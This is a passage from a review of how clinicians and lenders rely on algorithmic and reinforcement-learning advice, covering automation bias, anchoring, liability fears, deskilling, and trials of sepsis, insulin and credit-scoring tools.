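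Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a prediction from an image-recognition model that did not use RL. A laboratory needs to know whether the percentage exceeds 25, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Among the 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one 29 times and from a right answer to the model's wrong one 38 times, a net loss of 9 right answers.

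The experts' estimates nevertheless became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Advice can therefore improve estimates overall while moving more of them to the wrong side of a decision threshold.

The study's headline 7% rate of automation bias is the 38 harmful changes as a share of all 560 estimates. It understates how often experts gave way to bad advice, because the model was right for many of those estimates. But it may also include changes that the model did not cause, because experts who look at the same image twice often give different answers, and the study had no group that made both estimates unaided.

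### Anchoring on a suggested number

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, even if the number is irrelevant. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to separate the influences on experts' final estimates. The coefficient was 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 for the model's prediction. The prediction had less influence when it was poor, but the influence did not disappear.

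These coefficients probably exaggerate the anchoring. An expert who looks at an image again may notice tumour cells that she missed the first time. Her second estimate then moves towards the truth, and so towards any reasonably accurate prediction, even one she has not seen.

Nagendran and colleagues tested how 86 intensive care doctors responded to doses suggested by the AI Clinician, an RL system. After four practice cases, each doctor chose the next hour's fluid and vasopressor doses for 12 patients described on a screen. Some cases showed only the patient's data. Others added the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's suggestion, or that suggestion with a simple explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how far each addition moved the doses from those chosen with the patient's data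 alone.

| Information added | Shift in fluid (ml/hour) | p-value | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The shifts include movement in either direction, so some of each would appear by chance even if the doctors ignored the added information. Only the AI suggestions produced statistically significant shifts. This does not show that doctors trust a machine more than their peers, because the two kinds of advice also looked different. The AI Clinician's advice was a single dose, while the peer information was a graph of the whole range of doses, which offers no obvious number to anchor on. The peers' doses also differed from the AI's, and the reported tests compare each kind of advice with no advice but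 do not compare the two kinds directly.

Suggestions above the usual dose made the doctors' choices more varied, and suggestions below it made them more alike. This may be because only some doctors will follow an aggressive suggestion. In that case, the average shift could be moderate even if a few doctors moved most of the way to a dangerous dose.

Doctors' enthusiasm for AI and years of experience were at most very weakly linked to how closely they followed the suggestions. In the pathology experiment, however, reliance fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 with each step up in experience, from under five years to over fifteen. A hospital therefore can't assume that senior staff or AI sceptics are immune to over-reliance.

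### Checking less once advice has proved good

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave the classic account of automation bias in 2010. As Rosbach and colleagues summarise it, people stop checking automated suggestions because they come to regard them as infallible. They may then make an omission error, missing a problem because the system did not flag it, or a commission error, acting on a wrong suggestion without examining it. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that faulty decision support made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

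People have limited time and attention, and when a task demands more than they can process, they may accept a suggestion without verifying it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives this as part of its explanation of over-reliance on language models, but it applies to any adviser. A physician who has checked many suggestions and found them all sound may well do better to spend her next ten minutes on another patient than on checking another suggestion.

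A run of good suggestions is weaker evidence of a model's reliability than it seems. A model that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of giving 20 good suggestions in a row. Its errors may also be concentrated in unusual patients, whom the run may not have included. A physician who checks suggestions less carefully after 20 ordinary cases has no evidence from those cases about how the model performs on patients with kidney failure.

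There is little direct evidence that professionals check less when software gives them suggestions. Some of it comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) on the screen while the physician examines the bowel. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which physicians' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such software. In the paper's own trial, however, physicians took longer over the examination when the software was on, perhaps because they had to deal with false alarms.

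In Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors took 79 seconds per case with a plain AI suggestion and 83 seconds without any advice, not a significant difference. Time is a crude measure of checking, since a doctor can spend 80 seconds looking for reasons to accept a dose. None of these studies tracked how checking changed over a long run of good suggestions, so that part of the explanation is plausible but unproven.

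### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half the images. Average reliance on the model, on a measure similar to the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Experts gave up a right answer for a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280. When they did so, their average error was 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

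The evidence for greater severity is weak. With only 19 cases in each condition and wide variation among them, a gap of 8 points could easily be chance. The evidence for greater reliance is stronger, but relying more on the model may not have been a mistake. The countdown also made the experts' unaided estimates worse, raising their mean error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, while the model was as accurate as before. If the model was about as accurate as an expert with no time limit, and their errors were independent, the best weight to give the model would have risen from 0.50 to about 0.56, which is almost the same size as the experts' actual change.

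Some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure, and others found less. A countdown also differs from a busy shift, in which a physician can spend more time on one patient and less on the others.

The experts' confidence was a poor warning sign of over-reliance. It rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when they had the model's help, and those who felt more confident with the model relied on it more. Those who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on it slightly less. If a supervisor asks a hurried physician whether she is sure of her decision, her answer may therefore only reflect how reassuring she found the suggestion.

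### Learning little from outcomes

Professionals could recover from misplaced trust if they noticed that the advice was not working. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. It was not an RL model and did not suggest an action, but its labels obviously hinted at one. After each decision, the physician immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

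The labels were false. In the experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

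| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

Following a false label can produce evidence that seems to support it. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover (0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20%), compared with 48% of the others. This difference arises only because the physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often, but it makes the label look right to anyone who compares overall recovery. The physicians also left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug.

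With the useless drug, overall recovery was the same in both groups, so this explanation does not hold. Vinas and colleagues instead suggest an illusion of causality, in which a physician who treats most patients sees many treatments followed by recoveries and may overlook that untreated patients recover just as often. This illusion is well known in experiments without AI, and the study had no unlabelled group for comparison. Therefore, only the difference of about 20 points between the two groups can be attributed to the labels, not the whole overestimate.

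Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been sensibly deferring instead of failing to learn. Doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, so many probably assumed it had. This is a good defence of the early decisions, but it is less convincing after 60 patients, especially since the final question was about what the drug had done, not what the protocol recommended.

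Every label in the study was attributed to an AI, so the study does not show that a label from an AI is more persuasive than one from a person. An earlier version with members of the public produced much the same pattern without emphasising AI. Physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability also did not predict how far they followed it.

### Fear of blame for disagreeing

A physician may also follow a suggestion she believes is worse than the alternative, because she expects to be blamed if she refuses it and the patient comes to harm. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment on this kind of blame with 282 mock jurors. They read about a patient with a suspected stroke. An AI had correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Another doctor then gave the patient a drug that makes bleeding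 worse, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage.

In the mock cases, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it alone and then again with the AI's result. The mistake and the injury were the same in both cases. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the lower share was close to the share in cases without AI. Ignoring a correct AI result in a single reading therefore seems to have added about 20 percentage points to the share of jurors who sided with the patient.

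Consistent with this, an earlier study by the same team found that potential jurors held a radiologist more liable for a missed diagnosis if an AI had found the problem, and less so if they saw data on the AI's accuracy (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). According to AJMC's article, jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist whose wrong conclusion matched the AI's. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that people may believe AI is more accurate than it is, which would make contradicting it look worse.

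An invented example shows how this could distort a treatment decision. A physician expects her own choice of treatment to harm 10 patients in 100 and the model's suggestion to harm 12. If a harmed patient sues, she expects jurors to blame her 75% of the time if she overrode the model and 50% of the time if she followed it. If every harmed patient sued, she would expect to be blamed in 7.5 cases per 100 patients when using her own judgement and in 6 when following the model. Following the model would therefore reduce her legal risk by a fifth, even though she expects it to harm two more patients in every 100.

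Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as typically unintentional. That description fits anchoring, but not a physician who defers to the model to protect herself. She already doubts the suggestion, so better information about the model's errors would not change her choice.

The experiment's main limitation is that it measured blame rather than clinical decisions, so the link from jurors' judgements to physicians' behaviour is still an assumption. It shows that physicians may have an incentive to defer to the AI, but not how often they act on it. The participants also read a short description and answered alone, without lawyers, expert witnesses or a jury's discussion. Because the AI in the description was right, the experiment doesn't show how jurors would judge a physician who followed bad advice.

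### Losing the skill needed to disagree

A professional who relies on a tool for months may become worse at the task itself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes field evidence of this from a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced physicians did without polyp-detection software in the three months before and the three months after their four centres introduced it. The share in which the physician found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

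This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. According to the review, a different mix of patients, a seasonal change or an existing trend could also explain the drop. The drop remained after statistical adjustment, but three months on either side is a short period for ruling out these causes.

Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of the software, and recorded how often each found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced physicians, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced physicians, the rate hardly changed: it was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate.

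The two results may be compatible. The Polish physicians were still using the software in some procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might fade once physicians work alone again. They could also have missed a real loss in their trial. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.76 to 1.12) is compatible with a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced group was gaining practice over about two years, which could have hidden any harm from the software. Three of its seven members also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

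Software may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with such software had better results in later colonoscopies. Their study was retrospective and covered only six physicians, so differences in talent or teaching could account for the result. Finding polyps is also a visual skill, and the ability to choose a drug dose may not decline or improve in the same way.

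If skill does decline, the usual measures can make the model look better. In the earlier example, advice added 39 correct decisions per 1,000. If the physician now gets 50 more cases wrong on her own, and the model is right in 30 of them, the cases where only the model is right rise to 120 and those where only she is right fall to 40. At the same adoption rates, the model now adds 68 correct decisions (120 × 0.7 − 40 × 0.4), and harmful adoptions fall from 24 to 16. But she and the model together make 21 fewer correct decisions than before, because she makes 50 fewer on her own and the advice adds only 29 more. A hospital that only compares her current work with and without the model would miss this loss.

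### What RL adds

Anchoring, haste and fear of blame can affect how people use any advisory tool. RL suggestions bring further difficulties because each is one step in a sequence, its results arrive late, and there is often no agreed right answer. A written treatment protocol can share these features, but clinicians can usually read the reasoning behind it.

Because the model plans ahead, a physician who sees an oddly low fluid dose cannot easily tell whether it is an error or the start of a sound plan. If she accepts such doses, she will let some errors through, but if she rejects them all, she will lose the benefit of the model's planning. A trader faces the same problem when a model holds back shares early in the day.

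Repeated suggestions can also move a professional further than measuring any single decision would show. Suppose a physician would give 4 units of insulin an hour and the model keeps suggesting 8. She moves halfway, to 6. An hour later she starts from 6 and moves halfway again, to 7, and an hour after that to 7.5. Her weight of advice was 0.5 each time, but she has moved 88% of the way from her original judgement to the model's suggestion. This pattern is hypothetical, and a single-decision experiment could not detect it.

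Delay makes it harder to learn from outcomes. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study saw each result immediately and still misjudged the drug. The AI Clinician has a 90-day horizon, so a patient has had many doses from many people before the result is known. Even with perfect records, distinguishing a death rate of 20% from one of 25% takes about 1,100 patients in each group by the usual statistical standards. One physician will rarely see enough patients to detect that a policy is slightly harmful. She may notice a short-term effect such as a drop in blood pressure, but the model's recommendation may trade that drop for a better chance of survival.

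Researchers could compare the pathology experts' estimates with a reference answer, so they could tell which changes were mistakes. Nagendran and colleagues chose sepsis treatment partly because it has no such standard, and their written cases, unlike a patient in a simulation suite, could not respond to the dose. The AI Clinician's advice shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, but some of those changes may have been improvements and others mistakes. The experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors, but could not show how much of that influence was over-reliance.

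## Do clinicians make safer decisions with the suggestions?

Experts don't agree on a single right treatment for sepsis that could be used to judge a changed dose, so researchers have asked expert panels to rate the possible treatments, or have written suggestions so extreme that most specialists would call them dangerous. Insulin studies give more direct evidence about patients because they can measure changes in blood sugar.

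### Six difficult sepsis cases

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that recommends fluids and vasopressors but does not use RL. For each patient, the tool finds the 100 most similar past cases and groups them by which of 12 treatment plans the patients received over the next four hours. It then recommends the plan with the lowest hospital mortality, without planning any later steps.

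With 100 cases spread over 12 plans, some mortality estimates may come from only a few patients. Differences in how ill patients were can also confound the estimates. One sample screen recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors, because similar patients treated that way had the lowest mortality. But clinicians withdraw these drugs mainly from patients who are already recovering.

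The researchers first used weighted importance sampling to evaluate the tool on the records of 6,928 patients. The reward was 15 for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure.

| Patients | Tool's estimated value minus clinicians' | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Very different plans all plausible | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
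| Many plausible plans | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| Many abnormal test results and signs | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| High organ failure score | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

The overall advantage is suspiciously large. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so if the gain of 2.97 came from mortality alone, it would mean roughly 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The comparison between groups is more useful. Relative to clinicians, the tool did significantly worse when the plausible plans differed widely or when many signs were abnormal. Physicians are most likely to want advice about these patients, and a good average over all patients would have hidden the problem.

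The second part of the study was an experiment with 228 US intensive care physicians. Each read at least four of six written cases based on real, complicated patients. For each case, they chose a treatment for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. Five sepsis experts, who had not seen the tool's output, had already rated every option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

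Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one kind of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice, and these 225 decisions served as the comparison instead of a separate control group.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
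|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians achieved 56.3% with the single recommendation and 47.1% unaided. This 9-point difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (odds ratio 1.69, p = 0.077). Physicians given the single recommendation also did much better than the 31.8% the tool would have achieved alone, but this doesn't show the tool helped them, because they might have done equally well without it. The only two rows that differed significantly were the single recommendation and the options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12).

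The researchers planned to compare decisions on the full seven-point scale, but switched to the share of optimal decisions because it is easier to interpret. On the original measure, the odds ratio for the single recommendation against no advice falls to 1.22, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.67, so a benefit is possible but unproven. The tool may also have influenced the unaided decisions, since a physician could have seen its advice on earlier cases and become more careful or less careful.

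The recommendation did no detectable harm, even though it was often poor. But physicians sometimes followed it too readily. They chose the exact recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions with the recommendation and 8.0% without it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

Many physicians moved only part of the way towards the recommendation, which seems to have protected them. The researchers called a plan adjacent if it differed from the recommendation by one step in either the fluid or the vasopressor decision, but not both. When the recommendation was poor, the share of physicians choosing an adjacent plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8% (p = 0.09), and adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than distant ones. When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%.

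One case concerned a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53, who had already received a litre of fluid. After physicians saw the tool's recommendation, the share who chose a conditional plan, to add a vasopressor only if fluid did not work, rose by 24 percentage points. The tool could not have recommended this because none of its 12 plans was conditional.

Sivaraman and colleagues call this behaviour "advice adaptation" and think a surprising recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the patient. Some physicians described it that way, including one who felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely than the others to report second-guessing their plan.

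Anchoring alone could produce much the same pattern. Without advice, physicians' choices were already close to the good recommendations and further from the poor ones. If every recommendation pulled physicians one step closer, they would end up on the good ones and next to the poor ones without judging which were good. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data. With only six cases, the experts' preferred treatment may have been next to the poor recommendations by chance.

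The standard is also a matter of opinion. The experts had to discuss 28 of the 88 options because their ratings differed widely, and in some cases even the best option scored only 5 out of 7. Agreement with a panel's preferred treatment is a reasonable measure of decision quality, but nobody knows whether that treatment would have saved more patients.

There is limited evidence that physicians adapt RL advice in the same way. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes an earlier study in which 24 intensive care clinicians made decisions on real patient cases with AI advice, which came from the AI Clinician according to Medical Xpress (2023). Sivaraman and colleagues report that clinicians in both studies tended to accept the advice on fluids and adjust the advice on vasopressors. The earlier study measured whether clinicians accepted the advice, not whether the resulting treatment was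 better.

### Unsafe suggestions in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, ran their test in a physical room instead of on a computer screen. The 38 intensive care doctors examined a mannequin, read a paper chart and a working monitor, and could question a researcher playing a bedside nurse. A separate screen showed hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, supposedly from an AI system.

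The researchers wrote these doses themselves instead of taking them from a real system, and added explanations of the kind an RL model might give, such as how much better the suggested action scored than the alternatives. They told the doctors that the AI had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

Each doctor saw six patients, four with a safe suggestion and two with an unsafe one. An unsafe suggestion was an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient who already had high blood pressure and leaking heart valves. The doctor chose doses before and after seeing the suggestion, then said whether they would stop a machine from giving the suggested dose automatically.

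Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe suggestions (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract compares the 29% with 92%, a figure that also includes doctors who did not stop an unsafe suggestion but asked for a senior opinion. The 29% leaves out requests for help, so the like-for-like comparison is 83% against 29%. Doctors also asked for a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they had seen any suggestion, so some of those added to reach 92% may have asked anyway.

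A third of the suggestions in the experiment were unsafe, which would be unacceptable in a real product. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and doctors responded at the same rates as in the experiment, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe suggestions and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Stopping a safe suggestion does no harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good. But if the model is better than the doctor on average, stopping so many of its suggestions would lose much of the benefit.

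Doctors might also catch fewer errors when errors are rare. To establish some trust, Festor and colleagues made the first suggestion safe for every doctor, but two of the next five were dangerous. The experiment therefore could not reproduce the effect of weeks of good advice on how carefully a doctor checks.

Doctors were sometimes influenced by a suggestion even when they rejected it. On average, they changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 µg/kg/min after an unsafe suggestion and by 0.01 after a safe one. They changed the fluid rate by 40 ml an hour after an unsafe suggestion and by 80 after a safe one. The unsafe vasopressor suggestions were further from normal practice, so giving them even a little weight could change the dose substantially. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe suggestions.

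No group chose doses twice without seeing a suggestion, so some of these changes may have been second thoughts that the doctors would have had anyway. The doctors most influenced by unsafe suggestions also tended to ask for a senior opinion, which could stop the changed dose from reaching the patient if a senior colleague is available on the ward.

Junior doctors, those with less than five years in intensive care, did not differ significantly from seniors in how often they stopped unsafe suggestions, but they asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of stopping the suggestion. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe dose they had refused. A doctor who correctly refuses a suggestion can therefore still be persuaded to accept it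 if the rest of the team trusts the software more than the doctor does.

The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked more at the AI screen after an unsafe suggestion than after a safe one, but did not spend significantly more time looking at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They seem to have recognised the extreme doses as wrong without further investigation. To notice a more ordinary error, such as a dose slightly too high for someone with a weak heart, doctors might need to go back to the patient's data.

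Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate. The doctors were also under no time pressure, as they had about seven minutes planned for each patient and nobody else to look after. They made only one decision per patient, whereas an RL model could cause harm through a series of doses that each look acceptable. The 83% is therefore best read as how often doctors catch gross errors under favourable conditions. The rate for subtle errors on a busy night could be much lower.

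### Insulin suggestions for hospital patients

The clearest example of RL advice reaching patients is RL-DITR, the insulin model in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. Its developers trained a patient model on the records of 12,981 hospital patients to predict how blood sugar will respond to insulin. The RL policy learned by trying doses on this patient model. The developers also trained the policy to imitate clinicians, so that its doses would stay within the range clinicians consider reasonable.

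That restraint was sensible because the patient model was not very accurate. Its blood sugar predictions were wrong by more than 2 mmol/L (about 38 mg/dL) on average, and the target range runs only from 3.9 to 10 mmol/L. A policy trained on such a model without restraint could learn to rely on its errors.

Before the trial, endocrinologists reviewed 40 of the suggested insulin regimens at the bedside. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, the share they adopted rose to 77.5%. The developers interpret this as growing trust through use. The endocrinologists may have learned to recognise good suggestions, but familiarity could also have made them more likely to adopt poor ones.

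In the 2023 trial, 16 patients received five days of treatment guided by RL-DITR, and physicians adopted 90.2% of its suggestions. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L on the first day to 8.6 on the last, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

The trial had no control group, so it could not show that physicians' decisions were better or safer with the suggestions than without them. All the patients had come into hospital to bring their blood sugar under control, and it would probably also have fallen if physicians had chosen the doses without the system. The trial did show that physicians could use the system for a few days without an obvious safety problem.

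Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, report a randomised comparison for a different system, iNCDSS. Several of the researchers had also worked on RL-DITR, but the paper describes iNCDSS only as using machine-learning algorithms and health records, and cites a separate study for its development. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, also describe it as driven by machine learning. Neither paper calls it RL, so the results are evidence about AI dosing advice in general.

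The trial included 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes in three Shanghai hospitals. For 75, iNCDSS calculated the next day's insulin and physicians reviewed its recommendation on their morning round. For the other 74, endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience chose the doses. Sensors recorded every patient's blood sugar for five days, but neither the patients nor the physicians could see the readings.

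Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, compared with 73.6% in the other group. After adjustment, the estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), or about 39 more minutes in range a day (from 39 fewer to 115 more).

This trial tested for noninferiority, meaning that the new treatment is not unacceptably worse than the old one. Ying and colleagues decided in advance that a loss of up to 6 points, or 86 minutes a day, would be acceptable. The interval rules out a loss that large, so iNCDSS met the test for noninferiority. Because the interval also includes zero, the trial did not show that iNCDSS was better than the endocrinologists.

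Time with glucose below 54 mg/dL did not differ significantly between the groups, and no patient in either group fell below 40 mg/dL. These results are reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out an uncommon harm. If none of 75 patients has a particular event, the true risk could still be almost 4%, using the usual 95% confidence level.

The trial compared doses from iNCDSS, checked by ward physicians, with doses chosen by highly experienced specialists. It therefore also doesn't show whether the same kind of physician does better with the tool than without it. Matching those specialists would be valuable in a hospital with few of them. But the trial took place in endocrinology wards and excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, so it doesn't establish that a non-specialist could use iNCDSS safely on sicker patients.

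### What adopting 752 of 760 suggestions can mean

Physicians in the trial adopted 752 of iNCDSS's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. Ying and colleagues present this as a sign that the tool is useful. It may be, but physicians who over-relied on the tool could also have adopted this many recommendations.

The 98.9% adoption rate doesn't show whether the physicians rejected the right recommendations. If 8 of the 760 recommendations were worse than what the physicians would have prescribed, and they rejected exactly those 8, their judgement would have been perfect. The adoption rate would be the same if 40 were worse and the physicians rejected 8 of them and accepted the other 32, but they would then have over-relied on the tool in 80% of the cases where their own judgement was better.

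The patients' results can't show which of these possibilities is correct. If each of the 32 worse doses had lowered a patient's time in range by 10 percentage points, each on a separate day, the average over the group's 375 patient-days would have fallen by less than 1 point. The trial's confidence interval is almost 11 points wide. A good average result therefore shows that most of the recommendations were sound, but not that physicians would have caught the unsound ones.

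The trial's design may also have encouraged physicians to accept the tool's recommendations. Its purpose was to test doses based on iNCDSS, so physicians may have overridden a recommendation only when they saw a strong reason to. With so few overrides, the joint policy was almost identical to the tool's, so the trial in effect tested the tool. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would have needed to record each physician's intended dose before showing the recommendation, as Festor and colleagues did, and then judge which dose was better.

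Other randomised trials of insulin tools do not fill this gap. Rodrigues and colleagues searched up to July 2026 and found seven randomised trials, including the iNCDSS trial. The tools ranged from dosing advice and mealtime calculators to conversational software and automated pumps, and the review does not treat RL as a separate category. No trial found an increase in severe hypoglycaemia. Most involved people with type 1 diabetes, and one had only six participants. The reviewers did not combine the results because the tools and patients differed so much.

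### Better diagnoses without clearly better results

Evidence about other kinds of medical AI suggests that better decisions don't always lead to better health. The Hindustan Times column *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* summarises a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. The column gives no sample size or confidence interval, so readers can't tell whether the AI had no effect on treatment failure or the trial was too small to detect one. Even a correct diagnosis helps only if the patient can get and take the right treatment.

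The same column cites an analysis of 52 studies in which help from AI raised clinicians' performance by seven percentage points, but most of the human–AI teams failed to beat whichever of the two partners did better alone. Both findings can hold because a clinician can improve with an accurate AI but still do worse than the AI alone by rejecting some of its good advice. In the sepsis experiment, physicians given a single recommendation did far better than the tool alone because the tool was weak on those cases. As the column describes them, neither the Kenyan trial nor the analysis was specifically about RL, and choosing a diagnosis differs from adjusting a dose every few hours.

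### The AI Clinician at the bedside

Testing of the AI Clinician has moved beyond past records, but its effect on patients remains unknown. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* outlines a first study in two NHS trusts in England. The system would run in "shadow mode", without showing its suggestions to the doctors on duty, so that researchers could compare them with the treatment patients received. In a second stage, the researchers would show clinicians the suggestions and assess how acceptable the clinicians found them. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrolment of 15.

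A study that small can reveal technical faults and some dangerous suggestions, but not whether the system prevents deaths.

A registry entry on MedPath describes the next study, XP2, which would run the AI Clinician in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. Searches found no results from XP1 or XP2. Either study may be finished but not yet reported, so the absence of results is not evidence that the system failed.

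Newer RL models are at an earlier stage of testing. Neither the OVISS researchers nor Desman and colleagues, who developed GLUCOSE, used their model's advice to treat patients.

*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), a protocol for testing an AI assistant for ventilated patients with sepsis and severe lung failure, suggests one reason why so few tools are tested in practice. Hospitals may want some evidence that a tool works before they allow such a test, but developers at an early stage usually have none.

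## Do lenders, advisers and investors make better decisions with algorithmic suggestions?

Field evidence on RL advice to finance professionals is scarce, and none of the studies below tested such advice. They examined credit-scoring models, a neural network that predicts loan defaults, and software that proposes a portfolio. One advantage they have over the sepsis experiments is that lenders eventually learn whether borrowers repaid, so researchers can judge decisions by money gained or lost instead of by an expert panel's opinion.

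### Letting suppliers adjust a credit line

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, report a randomised experiment with 428 companies that lend to their customers by letting them pay for goods after delivery. All the companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay late and recommended a credit line. At the end of November 2018, about half of the companies received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended line, while the others still saw a fixed number.

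The experiment compares suppliers who had more discretion with those who had less, so it doesn't test people against a machine. Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, though some needed a senior manager's approval. The amount they lent differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. The slider made departures easier because it changed the figure on the credit report that the approval process required.

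Credit2B did not record how lenders moved the slider, so the study has no override rate. Costello and colleagues inferred how lenders used it from the amounts they lent. The gap between the amount lent and the amount recommended grew 18% more in the slider group than in the group without it. The slider group made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and total lending did not change detectably.

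Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more in the slider group than in the other group. "Default" here means only that a current bill became up to 30 days late, but transfers to debt collectors also fell more in the slider group. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with accounts. Random adjustments would not have reduced late payment, and this pattern suggests that suppliers used private information, since they are most likely to have information the model lacks about the least visible customers.

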